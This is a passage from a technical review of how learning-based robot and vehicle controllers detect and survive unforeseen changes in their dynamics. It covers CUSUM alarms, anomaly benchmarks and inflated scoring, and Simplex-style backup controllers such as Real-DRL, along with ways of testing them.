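S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + ln[g(r(k)) / f(r(k))])

Here f is the probability density of the residuals in normal operation and g is their density after the change. The logarithm is positive when the latest residual fits g better than f. The maximum keeps the sum from falling below zero, so a long period of normal operation does not delay the alarm for a later fault. The rule raises an alarm when S passes a threshold.

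For a wind of 0.1, the logarithm works out to 10·r(k) − 0.5. Residuals of 0.12, 0.05, 0.20, −0.03 and 0.15 take the sum to 0.7, 0.7, 2.2, 1.4 and 2.4. None of them would have set off the single-residual rule, but together they suggest a wind. The table compares the rules, using a standard approximation for CUSUM. Its last column ignores the random pushes:

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the wind starts | Distance from the path after that delay |
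|---|---|---|---|
| One residual above 0.3 | 25 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 0.99 |
| One residual above 0.4 | 18 minutes | 25 seconds | 1.00 |
| Sum above 4 | 11 seconds | 0.28 seconds | 0.59 |
| Sum above 8 | 11 minutes | 0.54 seconds | 0.82 |
| Sum above 12 | 9.7 hours | 0.81 seconds | 0.92 |

Raising the CUSUM threshold by 1 makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer and adds only two steps of delay. When f and g are known and don't change, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay.

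With an unknown unknown, however, nobody knows g. In its place, Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, use the normal curve moved over by the smallest shift they want to detect. Larger shifts then set off the alarm sooner. In the robot's case, a wind of 0.3 takes the sum past 8 in about four steps. But someone still has to choose the smallest shift that matters. A wind of 0.04 lowers the sum by 0.1 per step on average, so the sum keeps falling back to zero, even though that wind would eventually hold the robot 0.4 from its path. Detecting a wind from the other side requires a second sum.

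### Tests on simulated robots and real traffic

A learned model can supply the predictions when engineers have no equation. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built an early set of benchmarks for this kind of detection, using seven simulated machines, from a pole balanced on a cart to a four-legged "ant" with 28 readings. For each machine they recorded 10,000 normal trials and 1,000 more for each of eight kinds of fault, which began at a random moment. Four kinds corrupted the sensors, for example by adding noise or a slow drift. The others changed the dynamics, through wind from either side, different gravity, or altered body parts and motor power.

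Danesh and Fern left out faults that made the policy fail almost immediately, because such failures are trivial to detect and leave no time for a warning. The remaining faults still did harm, with changed dynamics cutting the ant's average reward from 3,297 to about 2,000.

Danesh and Fern's main monitor used five neural networks to predict the readings 1, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and its overall accuracy was similar at all three distances. Longer predictions helped with slow sensor drift, which barely shows from one step to the next. But the monitor can't check a prediction for 20 steps ahead until those steps have passed, so the alarm comes at least that late. Danesh and Fern saw considerable room for improvement on most kinds of fault.

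Another problem in real traffic is that prediction errors vary a lot even when nothing is wrong. Guo and Su monitor the part of a self-driving car that predicts where other road users will go. In three traffic datasets, they found that the errors formed a low cluster and a high one. The high cluster held between 6% and 42% of the errors, depending on the dataset and the prediction network. Errors could shift from one cluster to the other with hardly any visible change in the number of road users, their speeds or the look of the scene.

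A single threshold suits neither cluster well. If the one-number robot's pushes had a standard deviation of 0.3 on gusty days, the 0.3 limit would raise an alarm at one step in six. Guo and Su therefore estimate which cluster each error belongs to and adjust the CUSUM threshold accordingly. Their method detected changes faster and with fewer false alarms than versions that did not adapt. It could still have trouble detecting an unforeseen scene that produces errors about as large as those in ordinary busy traffic.

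### Benchmarks for changed dynamics

Banerjee and Gupta argue that most detectors for this kind of data, several signals recorded over time, are unsuited to finding unknown unknowns because they test for shifts in the data distribution. An unknown unknown, as Banerjee and Gupta define it, changes the dynamics without changing that distribution.

They built eight benchmarks to fit the definition. Six are simulated, two each for drones, an F8 aircraft and automated insulin delivery. The other two use real recordings of blocked tubes in Medtronic drug-delivery equipment and of epileptic seizures in brain signals. The training data include ordinary anomalies but no unknown unknowns, and the test data include both.

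To check that the distribution had not shifted, Banerjee and Gupta used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of one variable. They found no significant difference between normal readings and readings from the unknown unknowns, but they did find one in standard anomaly datasets. A non-significant result does not prove that two distributions are equal, since a small sample can hide a difference, but the contrast supports their view that the standard datasets test something other than unknown unknowns.

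Others have criticised how researchers test detectors. Wenig, Schmidl and Papenbrock (2024), in *Anomaly Detectors for Multivariate Time Series*, write that existing studies use datasets that are not meaningful. According to *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), research on self-driving cars has covered a narrow range of detectors and conditions.

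### How scoring inflated the results

Banerjee and Gupta also found that many published scores depend on two practices that would be impossible in real use. One is point adjustment, which gives a detector credit for a whole fault if it flags any one moment of it.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 time steps, a fault lasts for 100 of them, and a detector flags 2% of all steps at random. It will typically flag 2 faulty steps and 18 normal ones. The usual score, F1, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty steps found. This detector scores about 3 out of 100. With point adjustment, it gets credit for all 100 faulty steps if it flags at least one of them, which happens 87% of the time. Its score then rises to about 92.

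Point adjustment also hides delay, because an alarm at the last step of a fault receives the same score as one at the first. On one of the aircraft benchmarks, a well-known detector called Anomaly Transformer scored well with the adjustment even though it detected the fault too late.

The other practice is to choose the alarm threshold using labeled test data. A deployed system has no such labels. To show the combined effect of the two practices, Banerjee and Gupta wrote AnomalySimpleton, a deliberately crude program that learns nothing. It calculates simple statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation, for one window of normal data and flags any test window whose statistics differ by more than a set percentage. With point adjustment and a threshold tuned on the test data, it matched or beat the leading learned detectors.

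### Recovering the equations

Their own method, SPIE-AD, monitors the equations of motion instead of the readings. It assumes that a few terms are enough to describe how the system changes. With three variables and terms up to second order, there are ten candidates, such as x, y, x² and x·y. For each window of data, a regression gives most candidates a coefficient of zero and estimates the rest. A neural network then adjusts the remaining coefficients, within a set percentage of the first estimate, until the equations closely reproduce the recorded signals.

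Each window thus yields a list of coefficients, ω. Let Ω be the collection of such lists from normal operation. The method scores a new list by

ρ(ω) = average of Ωᵢᵀω over all the lists Ωᵢ in Ω

that is, it multiplies matching coefficients, adds the products and averages the result. It then uses other windows of normal data to find an interval that should contain a chosen share of normal scores, such as 95%. This technique, conformal inference, needs no particular probability curve and no examples of faults. A score outside the interval raises an alarm.

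The guarantee limits false alarms only if new normal windows resemble the earlier ones, and it does not ensure that a fault will be detected. A 95% guarantee is also modest for a machine that runs all day, because at one window per second it allows a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

The score can miss a fault because it reduces all the coefficients to one number. If the normal coefficients are 3 and 4, a normal window scores 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. A fault that changes them to 7 and 1 also scores 3 × 7 + 4 × 1 = 25. *Detection of Unknown Errors in Human-Centered Systems* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, used the largest deviation of any coefficient, which would catch this fault.

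The table gives F1 scores without point adjustment on six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, UAVEMA (simulated) | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| Drone, UAVSimG (simulated) | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| Aircraft, F8Stuck (simulated) | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| Insulin delivery, AIDCartridge (simulated) | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Blocked tube, Medtronic (real) | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epileptic seizures (real) | 69.0 | 33.1 |

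SPIE-AD also outperformed the other methods on the remaining two benchmarks and on six existing real-world datasets. Nearly all the other methods' scores dropped to almost zero when they could no longer use labelled examples to set their thresholds. These are strong results for a method that has no prior examples of the fault. But its scores are more than 20 points lower on real data than on simulated data, probably in part because the simulators use the kind of short equations that the method looks for. Banerjee and Gupta acknowledge that it misses some real events.

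The 2024 paper shows that checking the coefficients can detect a fault earlier than monitoring the outputs. In a simple example with a fault at time 20, the coefficient check flagged the data from time 20 onwards, while the output monitor raised its alarm at time 30.1, after the system had become unsafe. In simulations, the coefficient check detected all ten blockages of an insulin cartridge, while the output monitor detected none. The coefficient check also detected nine of ten sensor errors modelled on those behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

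*Detection of Unknown Errors in Human-Centered Systems* counts only correct detections, so a monitor that raised the alarm constantly would have scored ten out of ten. The insulin results are more convincing, since the blockages produced deviations of 0.27 to 0.58 while six healthy runs stayed below 0.04. But those healthy runs also served to set the normal range, so they are not an independent test for false alarms.

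### Did the distribution really stay the same?

A change in dynamics can leave the distribution of each variable, considered separately, unchanged. It still shifts the joint distribution of the state, the action and the next state, unless it affects only situations that the machine never enters.

The fault that changes the one-number robot's factor from 0.9 to −0.9 leaves the distribution of x unchanged. The policy still commands −0.1·x, so the distributions of commands and of position-command pairs are unchanged too. The fault shows up in the next position, whose correlation with the present one changes from 0.9 to −0.9. The residual becomes −1.8·x(k) + d(k), and its standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.42. Nearly half of all residuals then exceed 0.3 in absolute value, so a simple two-sided test would usually detect the fault within a few steps.

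The general argument is short. The joint distribution is

p(s, a, s′) = p(s, a) · p(s′ | s, a)

where s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state. The last factor is the dynamics. If it changes for pairs (s, a) that the machine actually visits, the product cannot stay the same for every s′ unless p(s, a) changes as well, and in either case the joint distribution has shifted.

The benchmarks therefore show that monitors of single readings are inadequate, but not that data-driven detection is hopeless or that a monitor must recover equations. Danesh and Fern were already monitoring prediction errors in 2021. Anomaly Transformer, which learns how moments in a recording relate to one another, reached the 80.3 on the stuck-elevator benchmark without equations, though labelled examples helped set its threshold. Explicit equations may still be better when data are scarce, since a few coefficients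 are easier to estimate than an arbitrary joint distribution.

Some changes in dynamics are invisible to any passive monitor, including SPIE-AD. Suppose the robot's motor drops to half strength while new friction alone removes 5% of any error x at each step. The next position is 0.95·x − 0.05·x = 0.9·x, exactly as before. The data are unchanged because the policy only ever commands −0.1·x. The difference would appear when the robot issued a different command. For example, an emergency correction of half the error would leave 0.7·x instead of 0.5·x.

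### Measures of surprise

Some researchers describe the same problem as giving machines a sense of surprise. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares several definitions of surprise. Shannon surprise is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gave to outcome y for input x. When the model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width, Shannon surprise grows with the squared prediction error, so it amounts to a residual test.

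Rare outcomes are not always informative. If darts land evenly all over a board, each landing point is extremely improbable, but an observer learns nothing from any of them. Bayesian surprise instead measures how far an observation changes the model's beliefs, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Its weakness is that a model with a long history becomes "stubborn", in the paper's word, so new observations change its beliefs less.

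Suppose the one-number robot estimates the average push and then records one that lies ten standard deviations from that average. After ten earlier pushes, the Bayesian surprise is about 4.1. After 10,000, it is only 0.005, because one more observation hardly changes the estimate, although the prediction error is just as extreme in both cases. A robot with years of normal operation would therefore register almost no Bayesian surprise the first time it recorded something new.

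Wang and colleagues propose tracking how new observations change mutual information, which is how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. These changes can show whether a system is still learning about its surroundings or its knowledge has stopped applying. In simulations that included pollution mapping, a system that used this measure to decide where to sample and when to split off a separate model predicted more accurately than systems based on older measures.

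Whether mutual information reveals a fault depends on how the program calculates it. When the robot's factor changes from 0.9 to −0.9, the mutual information between successive positions is the same before and after, because each position predicts the next equally well with either factor. It falls only if the program pools data from before and after the change, since a position of 0.3 may then lead to either 0.27 or −0.27.

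### What an alarm is worth

Future of Life Institute's *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, a research proposal, recommends that AI systems consider as many variables as possible to detect anomalies. Adding sensors or tests can help a system miss less, but each added variable also brings its own false alarms. A hundred independent CUSUM monitors that each give one false alarm every 11 minutes would together give one about every 6 seconds. Restoring the original rate means raising every threshold by 4.6, which delays detection of the steady wind by about nine steps, or 0.3 seconds.

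False alarms also outnumber real ones when faults are rare. Suppose a drone meets a dangerous unforeseen condition once in 1,000 flying hours, and its monitor gives a false alarm every 9.7 hours, or about 100 false alarms for each real one. If the only response is an emergency landing that damages the drone 2% of the time, false alarms damage about two drones for every crash the monitor might prevent. If the response is to slow down for a few seconds, the same monitor may be worth having.

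A person with a blocked insulin tube can replace it and usually has time, but a walking robot that is already falling has no remedy and no time. Even when a response exists, it may depend on whatever has just failed. A car would normally respond by stopping, but braking on black ice can make it skid, and a drone cannot stop its motors in mid-air without falling.

An alarm that comes too late for one machine can still help others. If a car reports that its predictions failed on a certain bridge, the rest of the fleet can avoid the bridge, and engineers can add the recorded conditions to the next round of training. The alarm helps the car on the bridge only if that car has a safe response that still works there.

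## What keeps a system safe while it learns in unfamiliar conditions?

A machine about to leave its safety set needs a response that was prepared in advance and still works in the new conditions. Engineers often provide one by pairing the learned controller with a simpler controller they trust. This backup may do the task slowly or not at all, as long as it keeps the machine within its limits.

### A trusted controller in reserve

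The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha, one of the designers of Real-DRL, summed up the idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". A complex controller, such as an unverified neural network, normally operates the plant. A simple controller, verified against a model of the plant, runs alongside the complex one. A switching rule gives control to the simple controller when the plant comes too close to its limits.

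The one-number robot has limits of −1 and 1 and receives pushes no larger than 0.1. The trusted controller corrects a tenth of the error at each step, which keeps the robot within its limits from any starting point inside them. If an unverified network can command moves of up to 0.2 per step, a command and a push can together move the robot 0.3. The rule therefore has to switch to the trusted controller as soon as x passes 0.7 in either direction. The robot then stays within its limits whatever the network commands. If switching takes one extra step, the threshold drops to 0.4.

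This guarantee can be proved without analysing the network, so the network's weights can change at every step without affecting the proof. That makes Simplex attractive for learning on a real machine. But the proof depends on the trusted controller. In a steady wind of 0.15, that controller lets the robot drift past 1, so switching to it doesn't help.

Simplex is one of a family of methods called runtime assurance, which check a component while it operates and override it when necessary. Mao and colleagues argue that earlier designs of this kind assume the backup controller is safe. They consider this assumption doubtful when unknown unknowns make the plant behave very differently from its model. With Real-DRL, they try to relax the assumption and also use the backup controller to teach the learned one.

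### How Real-DRL divides the work

In Real-DRL, the learner acts only in an inner region, which extends to a fraction η of each safety limit. On the real robot, the safety limits are deviations of 0.12 metres from the target height and 0.6 metres per second from the commanded forward speed. With η = 0.6, the learner acts while these deviations are within 0.072 metres and 0.36 metres per second. The band between the inner region and the safety limits allows for delays in computing, communication and the motors.

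When the state reaches the edge of the inner region, a trigger gives control to the "PHY-Teacher", a controller based on a physical model. The software then does the following:

1. It inserts the latest state s(k) into the model, which gives the matrices A and B for that moment.
2. It sets a nearby goal, s* = χ·s(k). With χ = 0.3, the goal is 30% as far from the target as the robot is now.
3. It solves a set of matrix inequalities to find a matrix F, and applies the action a(t) = F·(s(t) − s*).
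4. It returns control to the learner once the state is back in the inner region.

The calculation applies only to a patch around the goal that extends to a fraction θ of each safety limit. The model therefore needs to be reasonably accurate only in that patch and only during the rescue, which is much easier to achieve than accuracy everywhere.

Recomputing the walking robot's model from its latest state adapts the model only to changes in the body's orientation, because A depends on orientation and B is constant. The update accounts for how a tilted body turns, but it does not measure friction, weight or motor strength, so the model stays the same if the robot steps from grass onto ice.

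The calculation also takes time. The team's faster solver took 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer, which fits within the 33 milliseconds available at thirty steps a second, but it took 36 on an Nvidia Jetson board and 150 on a Raspberry Pi. With η = 0.6, the buffer for forward speed is 0.24 metres per second. A robot slowing at 2 metres per second squared would cross that buffer in 0.12 seconds, before a Raspberry Pi that started calculating at the trigger had its first answer.

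### Two memories

The learner trains on stored experience, with each item recording a state, the action taken, the next state and the reward. Near-misses are rare, so a random sample from a single memory would contain few. Real-DRL therefore keeps the teacher's rescues in one memory and the learner's own experience in another.

For each training batch of L items, the number drawn from the teacher's memory is

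min(L, ⌈L·(ρ₁·V(s) + ρ₂)⌉)

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. V(s) is a measure of danger like the one in Phy-DRL, with a value of 0 at the target and 1 at the edge of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the safety limits. The designers choose ρ₁ and ρ₂. With ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, half of a large batch comes from the teacher when V = 0.5, and all of it when V = 1.

With the settings used in the experiments, the rule produced an almost constant mixture in one case and something close to an on-off switch in the other. On simulated rough terrain, ρ₁ was 0.01 and ρ₂ was 0.05, so the teacher's share of a 512-item batch rose only from 26 items at V = 0 to 31 at V = 1. For a simulated cart-pole, with ρ₁ = 10 and ρ₂ = 0.1, the batch came entirely from the teacher once V reached 0.09, which is 30% of the way from the target to the edge of the ellipsoid.

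Mao and colleagues report a cart-pole experiment that compared learners with one and two memories. About 90% of the learning took place under one friction condition and 10% under another. The test used the rarer condition and five starting states, with the teacher switched off. The learner with two memories stayed safe, while the learner with one failed. This supports giving rare cases more weight, but because the rarer condition had occurred during learning, it does not show how the learner would handle a new condition.

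### What the teacher's theorem guarantees

Let e(t) = s(t) − s* be the distance from the teacher's goal. The plant then moves according to

e(t+1) = A·e(t) + B·a(t) + h(e(t))

where h is the model mismatch. The key assumption is that the mismatch is bounded inside the patch:

hᵀ·P·h ≤ κ

Here κ is a fixed number, and P is a matrix from the solver that defines an ellipsoid inside the patch. The quantity E = eᵀ·P·e is 0 at the goal and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid.

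The theorem states that if this bound holds and the parameters and matrices meet certain conditions, the teacher keeps the plant within its safety limits, keeps its own actions within their allowed range, and brings the plant back to the inner region. The main step of the proof is the inequality

E(t+1) < α·E(t) + (1 + 1/φ)·κ

where α and φ are numbers the designers choose. For the real robot, α = 0.9, φ = 0.15 and κ = 0.01, so each new E is less than nine tenths of the old one plus 0.077. This is the same pattern as in the one-number robot. In the long run E cannot stay above 0.77, and a plant that starts inside the ellipsoid never leaves it.

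Like other worst-case guarantees, the theorem covers any sufficiently small disturbance, whatever its cause, but the published settings allow only very small ones. Since the ellipsoid must fit inside the patch, κ = 0.01 permits an unexplained change in forward speed of at most 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.018 metres per second in one step, an acceleration of 0.54 metres per second squared. A firm kick from behind would easily exceed the corresponding force on a 12-kilogram robot, which is about 6.5 newtons, or roughly the weight of a 660-gram object.

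Mao and colleagues set κ to 0.01 and do not report measuring the mismatch on the robot. The solver's assumption about the mismatch may therefore not hold for the actual ground and weather.

### Do the published settings satisfy the theorem?

The parameters have to meet two conditions. The takeover condition is

η < θ + χ·η < 1

Its left half ensures that the state lies inside the patch when the teacher takes over, and its right half ensures that the patch lies inside the safety limits. The return condition is

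(1 + 1/φ)·κ / (1 − α) < (1 − χ)²·η² / θ²

It ensures that the plant ends up back in the inner region. The paper gives two values of η for the real robot, 0.6 in the teacher's settings and 0.3 in the learner's:

| Experiment | η | θ | χ | Takeover condition | Return condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, teacher's η | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 < 0.48: fails | 0.77 < 1.96: holds |
| Real robot, learner's η | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 < 0.39: holds | 0.77 < 0.49: fails |
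| Simulated rough terrain | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 < 0.39: fails | 0.05 < 2.89: holds |
| Simulated cart-pole | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 < 0.71: holds | 0.81 < 0.96: holds |

Mao and colleagues write that their settings satisfy both conditions, but only the cart-pole settings do. On the scale of the one-number robot, η = 0.6 means that the teacher takes over at 0.6. The teacher's goal is 0.18 and its patch ends at 0.48, so the rescue starts outside the region the theorem covers. With η = 0.3, the rescue starts inside the patch, but the theorem no longer shows that the robot returns to the inner region. Any η between about 0.375 and 0.429 would satisfy both conditions.

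A further requirement, that two of the printed matrix inequalities hold together, is harder to meet. One requires the ellipsoid to fit inside the patch, and the other requires it to contain the takeover state with a margin. At the edge of the inner region, both can hold only if η·√n is less than θ, where n is the number of state variables. The walking robot has ten state variables and θ = 0.3, so η would have to be below 0.095. The cart-pole has four and would need an η below 0.25 instead of 0.7.

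The solver evidently produced controllers in the experiments, so the software presumably used somewhat different inequalities or values from those printed. The paper's pseudocode also swaps the theorem's limits on states with its limits on actions. These discrepancies may all be errors in the write-up, but the theorem as printed does not cover any of the published experiments, so their results are only empirical evidence of how the system behaves.

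### When the bound appears broken

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the bound in conditions such as natural disasters and snow squalls. The software therefore estimates the mismatch while the robot runs, much as a disturbance observer does. It adds a compensating action, calculated with a least-squares formula, only if the estimate exceeds the bound.

If the one-number robot ends up 0.15 further from its path than predicted, the compensation should move it back by 0.15 at the next step. The printed formula has the opposite sign, probably because of another misprint, and would double the push.

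With the right sign, compensation works well against a steady wind or a slope, where the last error predicts the next one well. It can respond to a kick only after the robot has moved. The theorem does not cover the corrected action. The extra force may exceed the motors' limits, and no result shows how much mismatch remains after the correction.

### The trials on a real robot

The team trained a policy in simulation and then let it continue learning on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree A1, for 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, or five minutes in all. Real-DRL kept the robot within its limits, but the policy that ran without a teacher did not. To test what the learner had learned, the team switched off the teacher in episodes 1 and 20. By episode 20, the learner kept the robot safe on its own.

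The team then added five disturbances that had never occurred in the learner's history, in three combinations: randomized Beta noise with a dropped weight; Beta noise with a denial-of-service fault and a kick; and Beta noise with a side push. The robot stayed safe in all three. Mao and colleagues present the results as videos and do not report the number of attempts or a failure rate.

These disturbances were held out of the learner's training, and combining them is more demanding than testing each alone. The random noise is the least informative of the five for judging the teacher as a backup, because the team added it to the learner's actions, which no longer reach the motors once the teacher takes over. The kick and the dropped weight affect the body whichever controller is active.

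A successful run shows that a design can survive a particular event, but gives little information about how often it does. A robot that falls in half of all such tests would still get through three in a row one time in eight. Even if the three combinations are treated as repetitions of one test, three successes are compatible at the usual 95% level with a failure rate as high as 63%. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 successes without a failure.

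### Rough ground and ice in simulation

A simulated Unitree Go2 robot had to pass four waypoints on uneven ground with loose stones, trees, rocks and unexpected patches of ice. The designs learned from scratch, and the team compared them after 4,500 episodes:

| Design | Waypoints reached | Outcome | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL (purely learned policy) | 0 | Fell | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | 1 | Collided | – | – |
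| Runtime assurance | 2 | Fell | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | 2 | Collided | – | – |
| Teacher alone | 4 | Finished | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | 4 | Finished | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

The teacher could complete the course alone, but with the learner added, the system finished 18% sooner and used 19% less energy. Almost all of the energy saving came from the shorter run time, since average power was nearly the same.

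Mao and colleagues report one result per design. A single fall shows that a design can fall, but not that it is worse than another. If all six designs were equally good and two happened to finish, the chance that these would be the two with the new teacher is one in fifteen. The ten-second difference could also vary from run to run.

A narrower comparison helps explain the pattern. The backups in the neural Simplex and runtime-assurance designs used a fixed model. On ground covered with random stones, the team's own teacher could not keep the robot safe with a fixed model but could with the updated one, even when the robot was kicked. Because only the model differed, this comparison is better evidence for updating the model than the table is, although it too consists of a video.

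### What changed from the 2024 version

Real-DRL grew out of a design that *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested on a cart-pole and a real robot. In that design, the teacher took over when V reached 0.65, about 81% of the way to the edge of the safety envelope, and stayed in control for at least ten steps. In Real-DRL, the learner regains control as soon as the state is back in the inner region. The older design had one memory, which it sampled evenly and in which the teacher's actions replaced the learner's unsafe ones.

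Real-DRL also changes the assumption about mismatch. The older theorem limits how quickly the mismatch may vary from one state to another, and its conclusion is that the plant's distance from the teacher's goal shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. That can be true only if there is no mismatch at the goal. A steady wind would make it false, because the wind would push the plant away after it reached the goal. Real-DRL's assumption is more realistic because its bound allows a steady wind that is weak enough.

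The older experiments isolate the teacher's value fairly well. On the real robot, Cao and colleagues' system stayed within its limits in its first episode with a teacher, while the same pre-trained policy exceeded them even after 20 episodes of learning without one. In the cart-pole simulation, friction was outside the range used in training. After two, three, four and five episodes of learning, only the version with a teacher stayed inside the safety envelope from all three starting states.

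### Safe regions that follow the wind

A backup designed for the worst case may intervene so often that the learner gets little practice. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) reduced these interventions by measuring disturbances during flight. Their small drone flew through a narrowing artificial canyon, where air from its propellers bounced off the walls.

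Before the drone acts, the software calculates every state the drone could reach over the next few steps under any disturbance within the current bounds. It allows the action if none of these states touches an obstacle and the drone could still get back to where it is now. Otherwise, a conventional controller takes over and the learner skips that training step.

The new part is how the software sets the bounds on disturbances. It calculates each disturbance as the difference between the drone's actual and predicted motion. A regression model then uses recent states, actions and disturbances to predict the mean and standard deviation of the next disturbances. The bounds extend three standard deviations to either side of the mean.

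Over five flights with each method, the software accepted an average of 63.1% of the learner's actions inside the canyon, compared with 25.0% with fixed worst-case bounds. These figures measure how much freedom the learner had, not how often the software was right to allow an action. Training also rewarded the learner for imitating the conventional controller, so the experiment doesn't show whether more freedom leads to better flying, which Hadjiloizou and colleagues leave for future work.

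The one-number robot shows the risk of narrowing the bounds. Under the old rule, which assumes a maximum push of 0.1, the trusted controller takes over at 0.7. If recent pushes have all been below 0.02, the refined rule delays the takeover until 0.78. If a gust of 0.1 then arrives just as the network commands its largest move, the robot ends up at 1.08, outside its limits, which the old rule would have prevented.

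Even if disturbances follow a bell curve exactly, about one in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. At the drone's fifty steps a second, that is about one every seven seconds in each direction of motion. Most of these would exceed the bound only slightly, so they need not cause a crash. But Hadjiloizou and colleagues state that their method does not natively handle an abrupt push by a person, which gives no warning in the recent data. The method is suited to disturbances that change gradually, such as the airflow in the canyon.

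### Unknown unknowns in the backup

The main objection to all these designs is that the backup controller is also vulnerable to conditions its designers did not anticipate. Mao and colleagues raised this objection to earlier Simplex designs, but it also applies to theirs. For example, the drone's backup controller was designed on the assumption that there would be no disturbances.

A simple backup controller is easier to trust than a neural network because engineers can state its assumptions in a few lines and look for ways they might fail. The system fails only if the network needs the backup and the backup fails. If the network needs the backup once in 100 hours, and the backup fails one of every 100 times it is needed, for unrelated reasons, the system fails once in 10,000 hours.

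However, the learner and its backup often fail for related reasons. Suppose the learner gets into trouble once every 100 hours, a fifth of that trouble happens on ice, and the backup fails half the time there. The pair then fails at least once every 1,000 hours on average. The two controllers may also share sensors, motors and a computer. If the height sensor gets stuck at the target height, its reading will never trigger the backup. A denial-of-service fault can delay the backup's actions as well as the learner's.

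Real-DRL handles an inaccurate model by updating it and compensating for the remaining error. This helps only if actions still have roughly the effect that the model predicts. Suppose the wiring of the one-number robot reverses at x = 0.6, just as the trusted controller takes over. The robot then passes its limit on the third step with compensation, compared with the sixth step without it. This happens because the software treats the effect of each reversed correction as a new push and responds with a larger correction, which is also reversed.

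Monitoring the mismatch is still useful because it shows when the backup's main assumption has failed. The robot could then stop if stopping is safe, and engineers could leave that rescue out of the learner's training data or examine it before including it. As published, Real-DRL stores the teacher's actions as examples whether or not the rescue succeeded. The reward attached to each example may teach the learner that a failed rescue was bad, but it doesn't show the learner a better rescue.

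Mao and colleagues propose a trigger that uses reachability analysis, as the drone's software does, to predict whether the plant is heading toward an unsafe state. The backup could then take over earlier, with more room and time to act. The prediction would still need a model and a bound on the disturbances, and would be too optimistic if either were wrong.

Backup controllers offer the most protection when the network causes the problem. If an unusual reading or an unlucky training step makes the network command something absurd, the motors and the ground still behave as the engineers modelled them, so a simple controller can take over. Backup controllers offer less protection when the ground changes, as on black ice, because the simple controller has to work with the same lack of grip.

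## How can preparedness be tested when nobody can list the dangers?

Anyone who chooses a test disturbance has already thought of it, so testers have to settle for disturbances that are new to the controller or to its developers. They can leave a known kind of disturbance out of training, or have other people choose disturbances without telling the developers. After release, the system encounters disturbances that nobody chose.

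### Why a team's own choice is weak evidence

Designers who pick their own test disturbances tend to pick ones they expect their system to survive. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) built HYDRA, a program that plans with an explicit model of its world and repairs the model when its predictions fail. They acknowledge in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* that they tested the repairs on a few changes they expected HYDRA to detect and handle.

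Researchers tested one of HYDRA's monitors on all nine published changes to Science Birds, a version of the game Angry Birds. The monitor predicts the reward for each shot and measures the error. Its score is the chance that a random shot from a changed game produces a larger error than a random shot from a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The monitor scored 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds, between 0.76 and 0.87 for three other changes, and between 0.53 and 0.55 for the remaining five, which included a sudden storm. The average was 0.67, so testing only the change in gravity would have overstated the monitor's overall performance.

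Passing tests is much weaker evidence of preparedness when the designers pick tests that suit the controller. Suppose a controller is equally likely to cope with 90% or 40% of unforeseen conditions. If it passes three tests drawn at random from those conditions, the probability that it is a 90% controller rises from 50% to 92%. Now suppose its designers pick the tests, and a 90% controller would pass 95% of them while a 40% controller would pass 90%. Three passes then raise the probability only to 54%. Mao and colleagues chose the five disturbances in the Real-DRL trials themselves, so those successes should be interpreted with similar caution.

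### Holding out a whole family

A stronger test leaves an entire kind of disturbance out of training. A team with eight kinds can train eight copies of its controller, each without a different kind, and test each copy on the kind it missed. The team can still train the controller it releases on all eight. The experiment measures how well the training method prepares a controller for a kind it hasn't seen, which is closer to what the team needs to know than a score on familiar disturbances.

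The team has to keep the results out of later design decisions. If a copy fails on late sensor readings and the team changes the training in response, late readings are no longer a held-out disturbance. The team also has to decide which disturbances count as one kind. Because training on an overly strong motor partly prepared the one-number robot for delays, a harder test would leave both out of training.

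Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, offers a way to choose the families. He divides an environment into four parts, each of which can change:

| Part of the environment | What it includes | Possible change for an underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Space and time | The size of the area, and quantities that vary across it, such as wind or grip | The currents reverse |
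| Structures | Kinds of objects and their properties, and what other agents believe | Unfamiliar kelp fouls the propellers |
| Processes | Motion and chemical reactions, the effects of actions, and perception | Chemicals near a volcanic vent degrade the batteries |
| Constraints | Natural laws, and other agents' goals and rules | A predator that ignored the vehicle now attacks it |

The framework can expose gaps in a test plan. Wind, ice and currents all change quantities that vary from place to place, so a team that has tested only these has covered one of the framework's four parts, even though wind and ice seem very different. Reversed wiring changes the effect of an action, and a late sensor reading changes perception, so both belong to another part, processes.

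Langley also hypothesizes that machines will recover more easily from changes to objects than from changes to processes. He expects a change that affects the whole environment to do more damage than a local one, but the machine should recover from it faster because it gets more data. To test these predictions, he recommends plotting performance over time, marking when each change begins and averaging over tens of trials. The changes must also matter to the task, since a robot that collects objects may not be affected by a new landscape colour.

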